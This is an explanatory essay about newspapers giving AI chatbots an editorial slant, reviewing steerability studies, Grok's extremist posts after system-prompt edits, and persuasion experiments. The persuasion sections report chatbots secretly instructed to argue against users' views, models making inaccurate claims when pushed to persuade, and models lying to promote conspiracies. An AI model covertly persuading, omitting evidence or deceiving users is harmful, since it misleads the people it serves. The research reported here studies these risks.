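The Financial Times uses a different method for Ask FT, a chatbot that launched on Anthropic's Claude in 2024 and answers subscribers' questions from the newspaper's own archive. There seems to be no good public test of whether a model leans further politically when it answers from an archive than when it answers without one.

### Grok

xAI is both the AI company and the operator of Grok, so nobody stood between the people who edited its prompt and the public. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. In July, the chatbot posted praise of Hitler on X. The company traced those posts to instructions that had been live for about 16 hours, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people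 who are politically correct. xAI said that the fault was separate from the underlying language model. If so, a few sentences were enough to turn an ordinary chatbot into an extremist one, and deleting them was enough to turn it back.

The evidence that prompt edits caused a lasting shift is weaker. Brookings cites a New York Times comparison of Grok's May and July versions, which found that answers had moved right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. That July, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. The version released the next day answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Brookings thinks xAI most likely produced the overall shift through fine-tuning. Grok had moved clearly to the right on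 the Political Compass Test, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, looked at the prompt alone. They started from Grok 4's real system prompt, asked the model general questions about politics, society and religion, and used a statistical test to compare batches of answers. The prompt differed between the two batches in 37 of 50 comparisons, and the test identified all 37 with no false alarms. The result shows that changing the prompt measurably changes the answers, but it doesn't show in which direction.

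### How far instructions move a model

Steerability is how much instructions can change a model's answers. Researchers who test it write the instructions themselves, so they know exactly what they told the model.

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues, with an emphasis on Asia and the Middle East. They asked each question directly, then again with a short argument for the opposite side, with arguments for both sides, with the wording reversed or in translation. Another model classified the 3,117 answers by stance, and a human check of 60 classifications found 58 correct.

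The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on only five issues, while Mistral-7B, a small open model, changed on 19. One opposing sentence reversed Mistral's stance on 14 issues, GPT-5's on three, and Grok-3-mini's on one. Some of Mistral's changes were due to instability, since it also reversed its stance on 11 issues when the researchers only paraphrased the question.

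The language of the question influenced several models more than argument did. GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, kept its pro-government position on Tibet and the South China Sea under every technique, though two techniques shifted its answer on human rights in Xinjiang.

These were all things a user might type. Alali and colleagues didn't tell any model to play a role, so their results show how firmly a model holds its default position under light pressure, but not how it responds to an operator's system prompt.

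Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested system prompts directly. In May 2026 they gave 12 personas, each 70 to 250 words long, to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. The personas covered four positions (economic left, economic right, social libertarian and social authoritarian), each at three strengths from moderate to extreme. Every model answered 70 questions ten times under each persona and ten times with none, giving 63,700 answers on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

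The persona explained about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona figures are high partly because they chose personas that spanned the political range. The low figure for the models is more informative, because it would have been higher if one model had kept to its default or refused.

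No model resisted strongly. On a scale from 0 to 100 for each axis, DeepSeek's model moved least, by 24 points on average, and Kimi K2 moved most, by 33. When the researchers explicitly allowed refusals in a follow-up test, the models refused 1.19% of the time. The models chose the neutral option for 38% of questions without a persona and for 2% under the most extreme left-wing persona.

The test probably overstates what would happen in a newspaper's chatbot. A model that must choose a single label can't hedge as it could in a three-paragraph answer. The personas were also much more heavy-handed than the *Ledger*'s prompt, which names a few policies and asks for accurate research.

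Under extreme personas, the seven models shifted on much the same questions, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.81. Under moderate personas, the correlations were between 0.34 and 0.46. So if the *Ledger* moved its mild prompt to another company's model, the chatbot would probably still sound conservative, but on a somewhat different set of questions.

### Do left and right instructions work equally well?

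Whether telling a model to take a political side works depends on how success is defined. Bućan and colleagues measured how far each extreme persona moved the models from their starting point and how far short of the target the models ended up.

| Persona | Average distance moved | Average distance still to go |
|---|---|---|
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |
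| Libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |

The models look easier to push to the right in the first column, but they had further to move in that direction, since six of the seven started on the economic left and all seven started on the socially progressive side. Suppose a model starts at 65 on a scale from 0 (fully right) to 100 (fully left). An instruction that takes it to 90 moves it 25 points and one that takes it to 10 moves it 55, but the two work equally well because each leaves the model 10 points short of its target. On economics, the left-wing persona brought the models slightly closer to its target than the right-wing persona did.

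A more extreme persona didn't always shift a model's answers further. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most radical left persona than under the middle one. Bućan and colleagues can't say why. Either a limit built into the models or a quirk of the questionnaire could explain it.

Smaller and older models are less reliable at taking an assigned side. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model tested moved in the intended direction when told to be "right-authoritarian", but telling models to be "left-libertarian" had mixed effects. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, moved right on economics when told to go left.

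A conservative newspaper can mostly overcome a model's default lean with a clear instruction. Without one, Truth Search cited conservative sources, but training still determined its opinions. A progressive newspaper has an easier time because the model's default will often resemble the paper's view where the prompt has gaps, so the editors may not notice the gaps.

Models have more trouble adopting the views of newspapers that combine left-wing positions on some issues with right-wing positions on others. In the tests by Bućan and colleagues, the models tended to shift on both the economic and social axes, even when the persona concerned only one. They rarely combined left-wing economics with traditional social views, or free-market economics with progressive social views, even in pilot tests that asked for those combinations explicitly. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee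 and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in eight open models from Google and Alibaba. The larger models kept the personas more clearly apart, but the authoritarian-left persona failed to make most of the eight more socially authoritarian.

A Catholic paper that wants generous welfare and traditional family policy might therefore get a chatbot that expresses only half its outlook. The *Ledger*'s prompt covers taxes, regulation and pay, but a subscriber who asks about abortion might get a conservative answer that the paper didn't ask for and doesn't agree with.

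### What else changes

None of these steerability tests checked whether the answers were true, since a response like "strongly agree" makes no factual claim. A useful experiment would ask one model several hundred questions with known answers under three prompts (a neutral one, the *Ledger*'s and the *Voice*'s) and count the errors under each, particularly on findings that embarrass the paper. There seems to be no good public test of this kind using a prompt that a newspaper would really write. Axios's test suggests that a source filter makes little difference, but it used only seven questions, most of them about well-documented events.

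Debevc and colleagues offer some indirect evidence, because they also had the models do ordinary tasks in character. The persona had a modest effect on hate speech detection, smaller than the effect of the model's size or the group under attack. When the models classified the sentiment of texts on particular topics, agreement was highest with no persona or a centrist one. A newspaper that uses the same model for a partisan chatbot and for moderating readers' comments would do well to leave the politics out of the moderator's prompt.

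Omission is even harder to test than falsehood, because someone has to decide what the answer should have included. With only two Calder studies, it is easy to see what the *Voice* left out, but real policy questions may have hundreds of relevant studies. There is no good measure of how much evidence a model leaves out when an operator tells it to take a side.

Refusals are easier to count, but they varied between tests. When Brookings asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its own political preferences, the model refused repeatedly. In the study by Bućan and colleagues, the same model took on every persona and moved 29 points on average. A model's reluctance to volunteer its own opinion is therefore a poor guide to whether it will voice an operator's. America.gov's refusals may come from an operator's instruction, and testers would find them with a questionnaire only if they knew to ask about elections.

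Long conversations are the largest gap in this research. Bućan and colleagues fixed the persona at the start and didn't examine whether it wore off. Alali and colleagues left out extended exchanges. Brookings put each question in a new chat, though it notes that Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved normally on standard queries in 2023 and became erratic only in long conversations. A subscriber who argued with the *Ledger*'s chatbot for twenty minutes might talk it back to its default, or might push it further right than the paper intended. Either would matter to the *Ledger*, and there is no good test of which is more likely.

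### Training a model to treat both sides alike

A model can also lean politically without any instruction from an operator, in ways that a political quiz would miss. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) describes "covert political bias", in which a model handles matching subjects from opposite political sides differently without openly taking a position.

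In the opening example, GPT-5.5 receives matching requests to criticise Christianity and Islam. It writes a long attack on Christianity under ten headings. It declines to make "a blanket attack" on Islam and offers a narrower critique that blames particular governments and movements instead of the religion. Either answer might look reasonable alone, so the slant is visible only when someone compares them, which an ordinary user never does.

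Phan and colleagues built a test from such pairs, including Obama and Reagan, socialism and capitalism, and gun control and gun rights. They asked each model to argue for and against both members of a pair, then had another model score the results on two measures. Sentiment consistency measures whether the tone and framing match, using a list of 38 manipulative techniques such as one-sided caveats. Helpfulness consistency, despite its name, is an average of how fully the model does what each prompt asks. A model needs to do well on both, because one that hedges about everything scores well on sentiment consistency but badly on helpfulness, while one that eagerly does whatever the user wants does the reverse.

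They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on roughly 500 prompts for each measure. The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a judge scores them and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. For the prompts about framing, the researchers first generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic as reference points. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, placed every new answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the reward was:

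reward = balance × helpfulness

The balance term is highest at 3, the midpoint. The reward multiplies the terms. If it added them, a vague answer could get the full balance score and still receive a fairly high reward. With multiplication, a vague answer gets little reward and a broken one gets none. For the other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
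|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The trained model beat every frontier model in the comparison on both measures, though it was far smaller than most of them. The training also generalized to a test unrelated to tone. Phan and colleagues used forced trade-offs to estimate how much the model valued the lives of different racial groups, and the values were much closer to equal after training.

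These are large gains for about a thousand prompts, but they depend on what counts as balance. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge the final scores, to avoid testing with the model that had supervised the training, and they report that other judges rank the models in the same order. But all the judges are language models, the kind of system whose balance is in question. The midpoint used in training also depends on the two reference answers. If the left-leaning answer is mild and the right-leaning one extreme, the midpoint will be further right than where most people would put it.

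A deeper objection is that the two halves of a pair may not deserve the same treatment. Obama and Reagan held the same office, but they had different records, and an honest critic might find more to say about one of them. If the evidence on one policy is stronger than on its counterpart, identical scrutiny should produce different answers. A judge that compares tone could score that difference as bias, and training on its scores could then teach a model to even out real differences. Phan and colleagues also use "manipulation" more broadly than most people would, since their usage doesn't require any intent to mislead.

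Consistency training concerns the model's default, so it doesn't conflict with an editorial line. It might help partisan operators, because it rewards a model for arguing either side as fully as the user asks. The *Ledger* and the *Voice* would each get a capable advocate, whereas today's models may write a better case for one than the other. The scores in the table don't show whether the trained balance would hold under the *Voice*'s instruction to leave out the job losses. A model trained to treat both papers alike could do so by hiding inconvenient findings for either of them.

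## How much does a slanted model change readers' opinions?

An instruction can make a model's answers lean left or right, but those answers may not change a reader's opinions. In experiments, one conversation with a chatbot that openly argues a case often shifts opinion by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. A chatbot that slipped a similar argument into everyday use for eight weeks shifted opinion by about one point. The effect of a newspaper's chatbot is probably somewhere in between, because readers ask it about politics but it isn't trying to persuade each of them.

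### How researchers measure a change of opinion

Suppose researchers wanted to know whether the *Ledger*'s chatbot turns subscribers against Calder's minimum wage increase. They could recruit 2,000 subscribers and ask each to rate the increase from 0 (terrible) to 100 (excellent). They would then randomly assign half to use the *Ledger*'s chatbot and the other half, the control group, to use a neutral one. Afterwards, everyone would rate the increase again. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any gap at the end comes from the chatbot or from chance. If the *Ledger* group averages 46 and the control group 50, the estimated effect is a four-point drop in support.

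Some studies report the share of people who end up on one side of an issue, rather than how far opinions move along a scale. That share can change more than the average position does, because a small shift can move people near the midpoint to the other side. Other studies use standard deviations, which compare the movement with how widely opinions already differ. An effect of 0.36 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile, while an effect of 0.034 would move them to about the 51st.

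Experiments can overestimate or underestimate how much a real news product would change readers' opinions. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Researchers guarantee the first step by paying people to discuss a subject, but a newspaper can't guarantee that its subscribers will ask about it. If one subscriber in 20 asks about the minimum wage, and the answer moves each of them 10 points, the average subscriber moves by half a point. Experiments can also underestimate the effect, because most consist of a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot, while a subscriber may consult a trusted paper's chatbot every morning for years.

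### One conversation with a chatbot that argues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of tests. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, who discussed 707 political positions with 19 models. Each model was told to persuade the person, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

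For a newspaper, the most relevant comparison is between conversing with a chatbot and reading a written message. A 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o moved readers' opinions 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved opinions 41% further. With GPT-4.5, conversation moved them 52% further than the message did. A chatbot that argued the *Ledger*'s case might therefore persuade more people than an equally good editorial. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but the tests in *Science* were far larger and are probably the better guide.

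Models persuaded people more with facts than with psychological techniques. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to focus on facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told the models only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, so rules against targeted persuasion restrict one of the weaker methods.

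Training had a bigger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This made a small downloadable Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an operator wouldn't need a leading AI company's permission to build a very persuasive chatbot.

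The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective techniques would move people 15.9 points, or 26.1 points if they started out opposed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

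The falsehoods themselves don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one Llama model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Making more claims of any kind was associated with more persuasion, and a model that makes 25 claims in a short conversation may run out of accurate ones.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, but a simple instruction to give only accurate information sharply reduced their ability to promote the theory. The *Ledger*'s instruction to report research accurately therefore probably matters most where the newspaper's position depends on falsehoods.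 The case against a higher minimum wage doesn't depend on them, so the instruction will weaken it much less.

A slanted model changes people's opinions less when their views are already settled. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around elections in Canada and Poland. In Massachusetts, where the chats were about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits, presumably because most voters had thought less about psychedelics than about Trump.

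Although the models were told to stay factual, those that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country studied. If the same is true of policy questions, the *Ledger* and the *Voice* could give the same model equally careful instructions, and the *Ledger*'s chatbot would still be less accurate.

Even a shift of 2 or 3 points is more than most political advertising achieves. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people, and the models were more persuasive. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so the same editorial line might influence readers more when it comes from one company's model than from another's.

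### Why AI beats expert debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested leading models against talented or experienced persuaders, including debaters and canvassers. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the subjects and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm. The strongest performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

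| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the models' lead over the debaters came from speed. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models then did no better than debaters who had spent two long sessions practising against them.

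The *Ledger*'s sample answer about the minimum wage is 65 words long, close to the length of a debater's. A newspaper that keeps its chatbot's answers short may therefore lose most of AI's advantage over a human persuader, whatever their content. An AI company could also check a limit on length much more easily than a limit on slant.

People in these conversations were bad at spotting errors. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up. A subscriber's statement that the chatbot seems reliable is therefore weak evidence that it is.

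When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A newspaper could keep repeating an argument, but these people had usually discussed each subject only once, so the follow-up didn't measure the effect of repetition.

### Slant that does not announce itself

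A chatbot with an editorial line usually shows it in how it answers questions. Fisher and colleagues tested something closer to this in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024). Democrats and Republicans discussed US political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without knowing which. In one experiment they formed opinions on unfamiliar topics, and in the other they divided up a city budget. People who talked to a slanted model tended to move towards its side, even when it was the opposite of their own party's. Opinions on unfamiliar topics are easier to change, but a newspaper's readers often ask about a subject because they don't know much about it.

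Writing tools can also shift opinions. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that they were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph that agreed with it. Their answers to a later survey also shifted.

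*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, extended this to more divisive issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even when people didn't accept the suggested text. The suggestions also moved people more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers attribute this to people in effect writing the biased view themselves, which can change what they believe.

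These results probably matter more for the *Ledger*'s newsroom than for its subscribers. A reporter who drafts every article with a conservative assistant sees its suggestions all day, while a subscriber may ask it one question a week. If the assistant gradually changes reporters' views, the paper's editorial line will become more uniform even though no editor chose that.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

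The researchers chose the topic in all these experiments, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people choose what to talk about.

They built a general-purpose chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After about four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the main experiment. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

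- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The secret instruction allowed the model to mention basic income, and add a sentence or two for or against it, when a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. The model could do this at most once per conversation, and was not to raise the subject if no natural opening arose. Participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

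After eight weeks, the covert chatbot had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues then treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. The covert chatbot shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the covert chatbot runs from −1.6 to +3.7 points, so on that question alone its effect could be zero.

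Putting the main results on the same 100-point scale makes them easier to compare. The conversions from five-point scales are approximate.

| What people experienced | Movement on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| One conversation with AI against a policy view (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 13 |
| One open conversation about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | 12 |
| Writing with a biased assistant (Particle.news) | about 12 |
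| One conversation about a US presidential candidate (Vargiu and Nai) | 2 to 3 |
| Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | 1 |

### Why the covert effect was so small

The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had not encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it.

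But rarity explains only part of the gap. The instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an estimate for the people it reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

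The model wrote little about basic income. The sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and people read them while thinking about something else. The effect may also have worn off quickly. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, it was 0.10 standard deviations. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because membership in that group depended on people's own behaviour.

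Velez and colleagues had earlier run a shorter test that more closely resembles a newspaper's chatbot. They paid two groups of people to discuss social media with a model. For one group, they secretly instructed the model to present social media as good for mental health whenever a user raised the subject, to leave out harms and to favour supportive sources in its searches. For the other group, they instructed it to give both sides. The one-sided model moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the open argument about basic income. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared by nine weeks after the instruction ended.

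This is close to the *Voice*'s instruction to leave out findings of job losses. The reader asks about the subject, and the chatbot's answer withholds one side of the evidence. The test suggests that such an instruction could have several times the effect of the stray remarks about basic income, at least on people who ask. The two original Calder prompts should have a smaller effect, because they require the chatbot to report research that counts against the paper.

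A permanent editorial line also lasts longer than any experiment. If each answer moves a reader slightly and the effect fades over a few weeks, a regular reader's opinion could stay a little to one side for as long as they subscribe, without drifting further each month. The basic income experiment is some evidence against a steady build-up, but its participants heard too few arguments to rule one out for a daily reader of political news. It also tested only one policy, while the *Ledger*'s outlook covers taxes, regulation and pay. Many slight pushes in the same direction might change a reader's general politics more than a study of any single issue would show.

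### Comparison with Fox News and CNN

Economists and political scientists studied partisan television long before publishers had chatbots. Fox News launched in October 1996, and cable companies added it in some towns years before others. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without the channel. The share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where Fox News was available.

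That figure covers everyone in a town, including the many people who never watched. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience. The channel didn't reach towns at random, so the result depends on cable companies not having chosen places that were already moving right. The effect remained when they checked for differences in earlier voting trends and local characteristics.

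In a September 2020 experiment, Broockman and Kalla paid a random selection of regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for up to seven hours a week, and used quizzes to check that they were watching. Many were strong Republicans, yet by the end of the month they differed from the other Fox viewers in what they knew about the pandemic, which issues they thought important and how they judged Trump. Most of the changes faded after the payments stopped and the viewers returned to Fox.

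Broockman and Kalla attributed much of the effect to "partisan coverage filtering," in which each channel reports the facts that suit its side, so its viewers learn a different set of facts. Viewers who switched also became more likely to think that Fox News would hide bad news about Trump. Experiments with chatbots have hardly tested the effect of story selection. Having a model argue about basic income doesn't show what happens to someone whose chatbot always recommends the story about the closed diner over the one about the night cleaner's free weekend.

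### Does a chatbot differ in kind?

Unlike a television program, a chatbot can answer a particular reader's objection and produce dozens of relevant claims on request. Conversations persuade people more than written messages do, which suggests that these abilities matter. A reader may also take an answer to a personal question more seriously than a remark by a presenter who is plainly performing.

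Still, the evidence points to a difference of degree between chatbots and television. When the models wrote at a debater's length and speed, they persuaded about as well as a coached debater. The influence of both media also depends heavily on exposure, and television has the advantage there. A viewer who leaves the news on for an hour gets the channel's choice of stories without asking for anything, while a chatbot mostly responds to questions. The people who watched CNN for a month probably absorbed far more political material than anyone did from a chatbot that mentioned basic income in passing.

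A slanted chatbot could become different in kind from a slanted newspaper or television channel if a publisher used everything the technology allows. A chatbot that recorded each subscriber's doubts, returned to them for months and chose every reply by its predicted effect would have no real precedent in either medium. The *Ledger*'s prompt contains no instructions to do anything like this.

### Readers who choose a paper they agree with

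Nearly all these experiments measure how far a model can move people away from what they think. A conservative newspaper's subscribers are mostly conservative, so its chatbot will usually tell them things they already partly believe, which leaves less room for change. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which conversations with a model were meant to either strengthen or weaken people's stated views on housing, immigration and economic policy. When the model argued against their views, people became less confident in them, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days. There was no sign that people became more confident when the model agreed with them.

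If that result holds for newspapers, a partisan chatbot is unlikely to turn its regular readers into extremists. But it could keep their opinions from changing if they would otherwise have used sources that include the facts it omits. The CNN experiment shows that committed viewers change their minds when they see the facts their usual channel leaves out. A *Voice* subscriber who would once have searched the web and found the study on young restaurant workers may now ask the *Voice*'s chatbot and never see the study. That subscriber's opinion wouldn't change, so a survey taken before and after would show no effect. To detect the effect, researchers would have to compare the *Voice*'s readers with similar people who had a neutral chatbot.

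Subscribers also don't have opinions on everything. Someone who reads the *Ledger* for its business coverage may have no view on a local water bond, and the experiments suggest that slanted answers influence people most on unfamiliar questions like this.

### Paid volunteers and large audiences

Participants in these studies volunteered and were paid, which could bias the results in either direction. Payment made people discuss subjects they would normally avoid and kept them in conversations that ordinary readers might abandon. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, participants also knew they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them wary. The volunteers were more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters as a whole.

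Outside experiments, evidence of AI persuasion is scarce. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if models were as persuasive in practice as in studies, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using them to visible effect, and finds no evidence of this. This is a good argument against very large effects, but it gives little reason to doubt small ones. Velez and colleagues barely detected the covert effect with more than 2,500 survey responses, so nobody would notice a shift of that size by watching an election.

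A small average effect can still involve many people. If a chatbot with a million regular users moved 1% of them to the other side of a question, 10,000 people would change sides. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But the uncertainty also grows with the audience. Given the margin of error around the 1-point estimate, the result for a million users could be anywhere from 37,000 people moving in the intended direction to 16,000 moving the other way.

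The total effect also depends on the slants of other sources. If the *Ledger* and the *Voice* have similar audiences, their opposing effects on Calder's average opinion may largely cancel out, even as their readers grow further apart. A slant that an AI company built into the model's defaults would push both papers' readers in the same direction, and neither paper would necessarily correct it.

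## Does it matter whether readers know about the slant?

Defenders of partisan newspapers argue that everyone in Calder knows what the *Ledger* stands for, so its readers allow for its slant. On this view, a chatbot with a known editorial line is acceptable, but one with a hidden line deceives people even if every sentence is true, because they trust it as they would a neutral source.

The evidence partly supports this argument. Many readers discount what a source says when they know which way it leans, but they don't reliably discount it by the right amount. Discounting also can't restore a fact the source left out.

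### The arithmetic of discounting

Suppose a reader thinks a job-training scheme has a 50% chance of working. A neutral newspaper reports success 80% of the time when a scheme works and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Out of 200 schemes, half of which work, the paper reports success for 80 that work and 20 that don't. Since 80 of its 100 success reports are right, a report of success should raise the reader's estimate to 80%.

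A newspaper that favours such schemes reports success for 90% of those that work and 60% of those that don't. For 100 schemes of each kind, it reports 150 successes, of which 90 are real, so a report of success should raise a reader's belief that a scheme works only to 60%. The newspaper can build this record without lying, for example by quoting the one favourable study of a scheme that failed.

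| What the reader is dealing with | Belief after "it works" | Belief after "it doesn't work" |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral paper | 80% | 20% |
| A slanted paper, and she knows it | 60% | 20% |
| A slanted paper that she takes for neutral | 80% | 20% |

After a report of success, the reader who mistakes the slanted paper for a neutral one is 20 percentage points too confident. Her errors don't cancel out across the 200 schemes. On average she gives a scheme a 65% chance of working, although only half of them work, while the reader who knows about the slant averages 50%.

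When the slanted paper reports a failure, both readers should believe it as fully as they would believe the neutral paper, because the slanted paper rarely reports a failure without good reason. This supports the *Ledger*'s instruction to report findings that count against it, since a sceptical reader has most reason to trust those findings.

An operator also has a motive to hide the slant, because a favourable report from the slanted paper moves an uninformed reader 30 points but an informed one only 10.

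Discounting correctly is harder than the table suggests, because the reader needs to know both the direction and the size of the slant. If she wrongly suspects the neutral paper, she stops at 60% when she should reach 80%, which is just as large a mistake. A *Voice* subscriber who knows the paper's politics may put less weight on its claim that employment did not fall overall, but she can't work out from those politics that restaurants employed 3% fewer people under 25.

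### Do newspaper readers discount?

Chiang and Knight (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, tested the idea on newspaper endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections. They first estimated how likely each paper was to endorse the Democrat, based on who owned it and how its readers already planned to vote. They then compared readers' voting intentions before and after the endorsements, using daily surveys covering about 32,000 newspaper readers.

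Predictable newspaper endorsements persuaded very few readers. The New York Times was 90% likely to endorse Al Gore in 2000, and its endorsement of him won over fewer than 1% of its readers. The Dallas Morning News did no better for George W. Bush. The Chicago Sun-Times was slightly more likely to endorse Gore than Bush, but it endorsed Bush, and almost 4% of its readers switched to him.

If readers ignored slant, every endorsement would have the same effect, and if they fully allowed for it, only surprising endorsements would matter. The data fit the second prediction better. The pattern was stronger among readers who called themselves moderate, so it doesn't just reflect partisans who read partisan papers and never change their minds. However, the effect was not statistically significant for 2000 alone, or when Chiang and Knight inferred a paper's politics from its city instead of its own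 readers.

An endorsement is also the easiest part of an editorial line to discount, because it is a single open opinion from a newspaper that people may have read for years. The choice of facts is harder to discount. Regular Fox News viewers had plenty of clues about the channel's politics, yet in a month of watching CNN they still learned things they had not learned from Fox.

People who look up an unfamiliar subject also seem to treat a chatbot more like a reference book than a columnist. When participants in the study by Fisher and colleagues did this, 81% of their opening questions asked what the topic was. About 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion, compared with 48% when they were dividing up a city budget. Someone who asks what a covenant marriage is has little reason to think about the model's political slant.

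### An "AI" label and a "conservative" label

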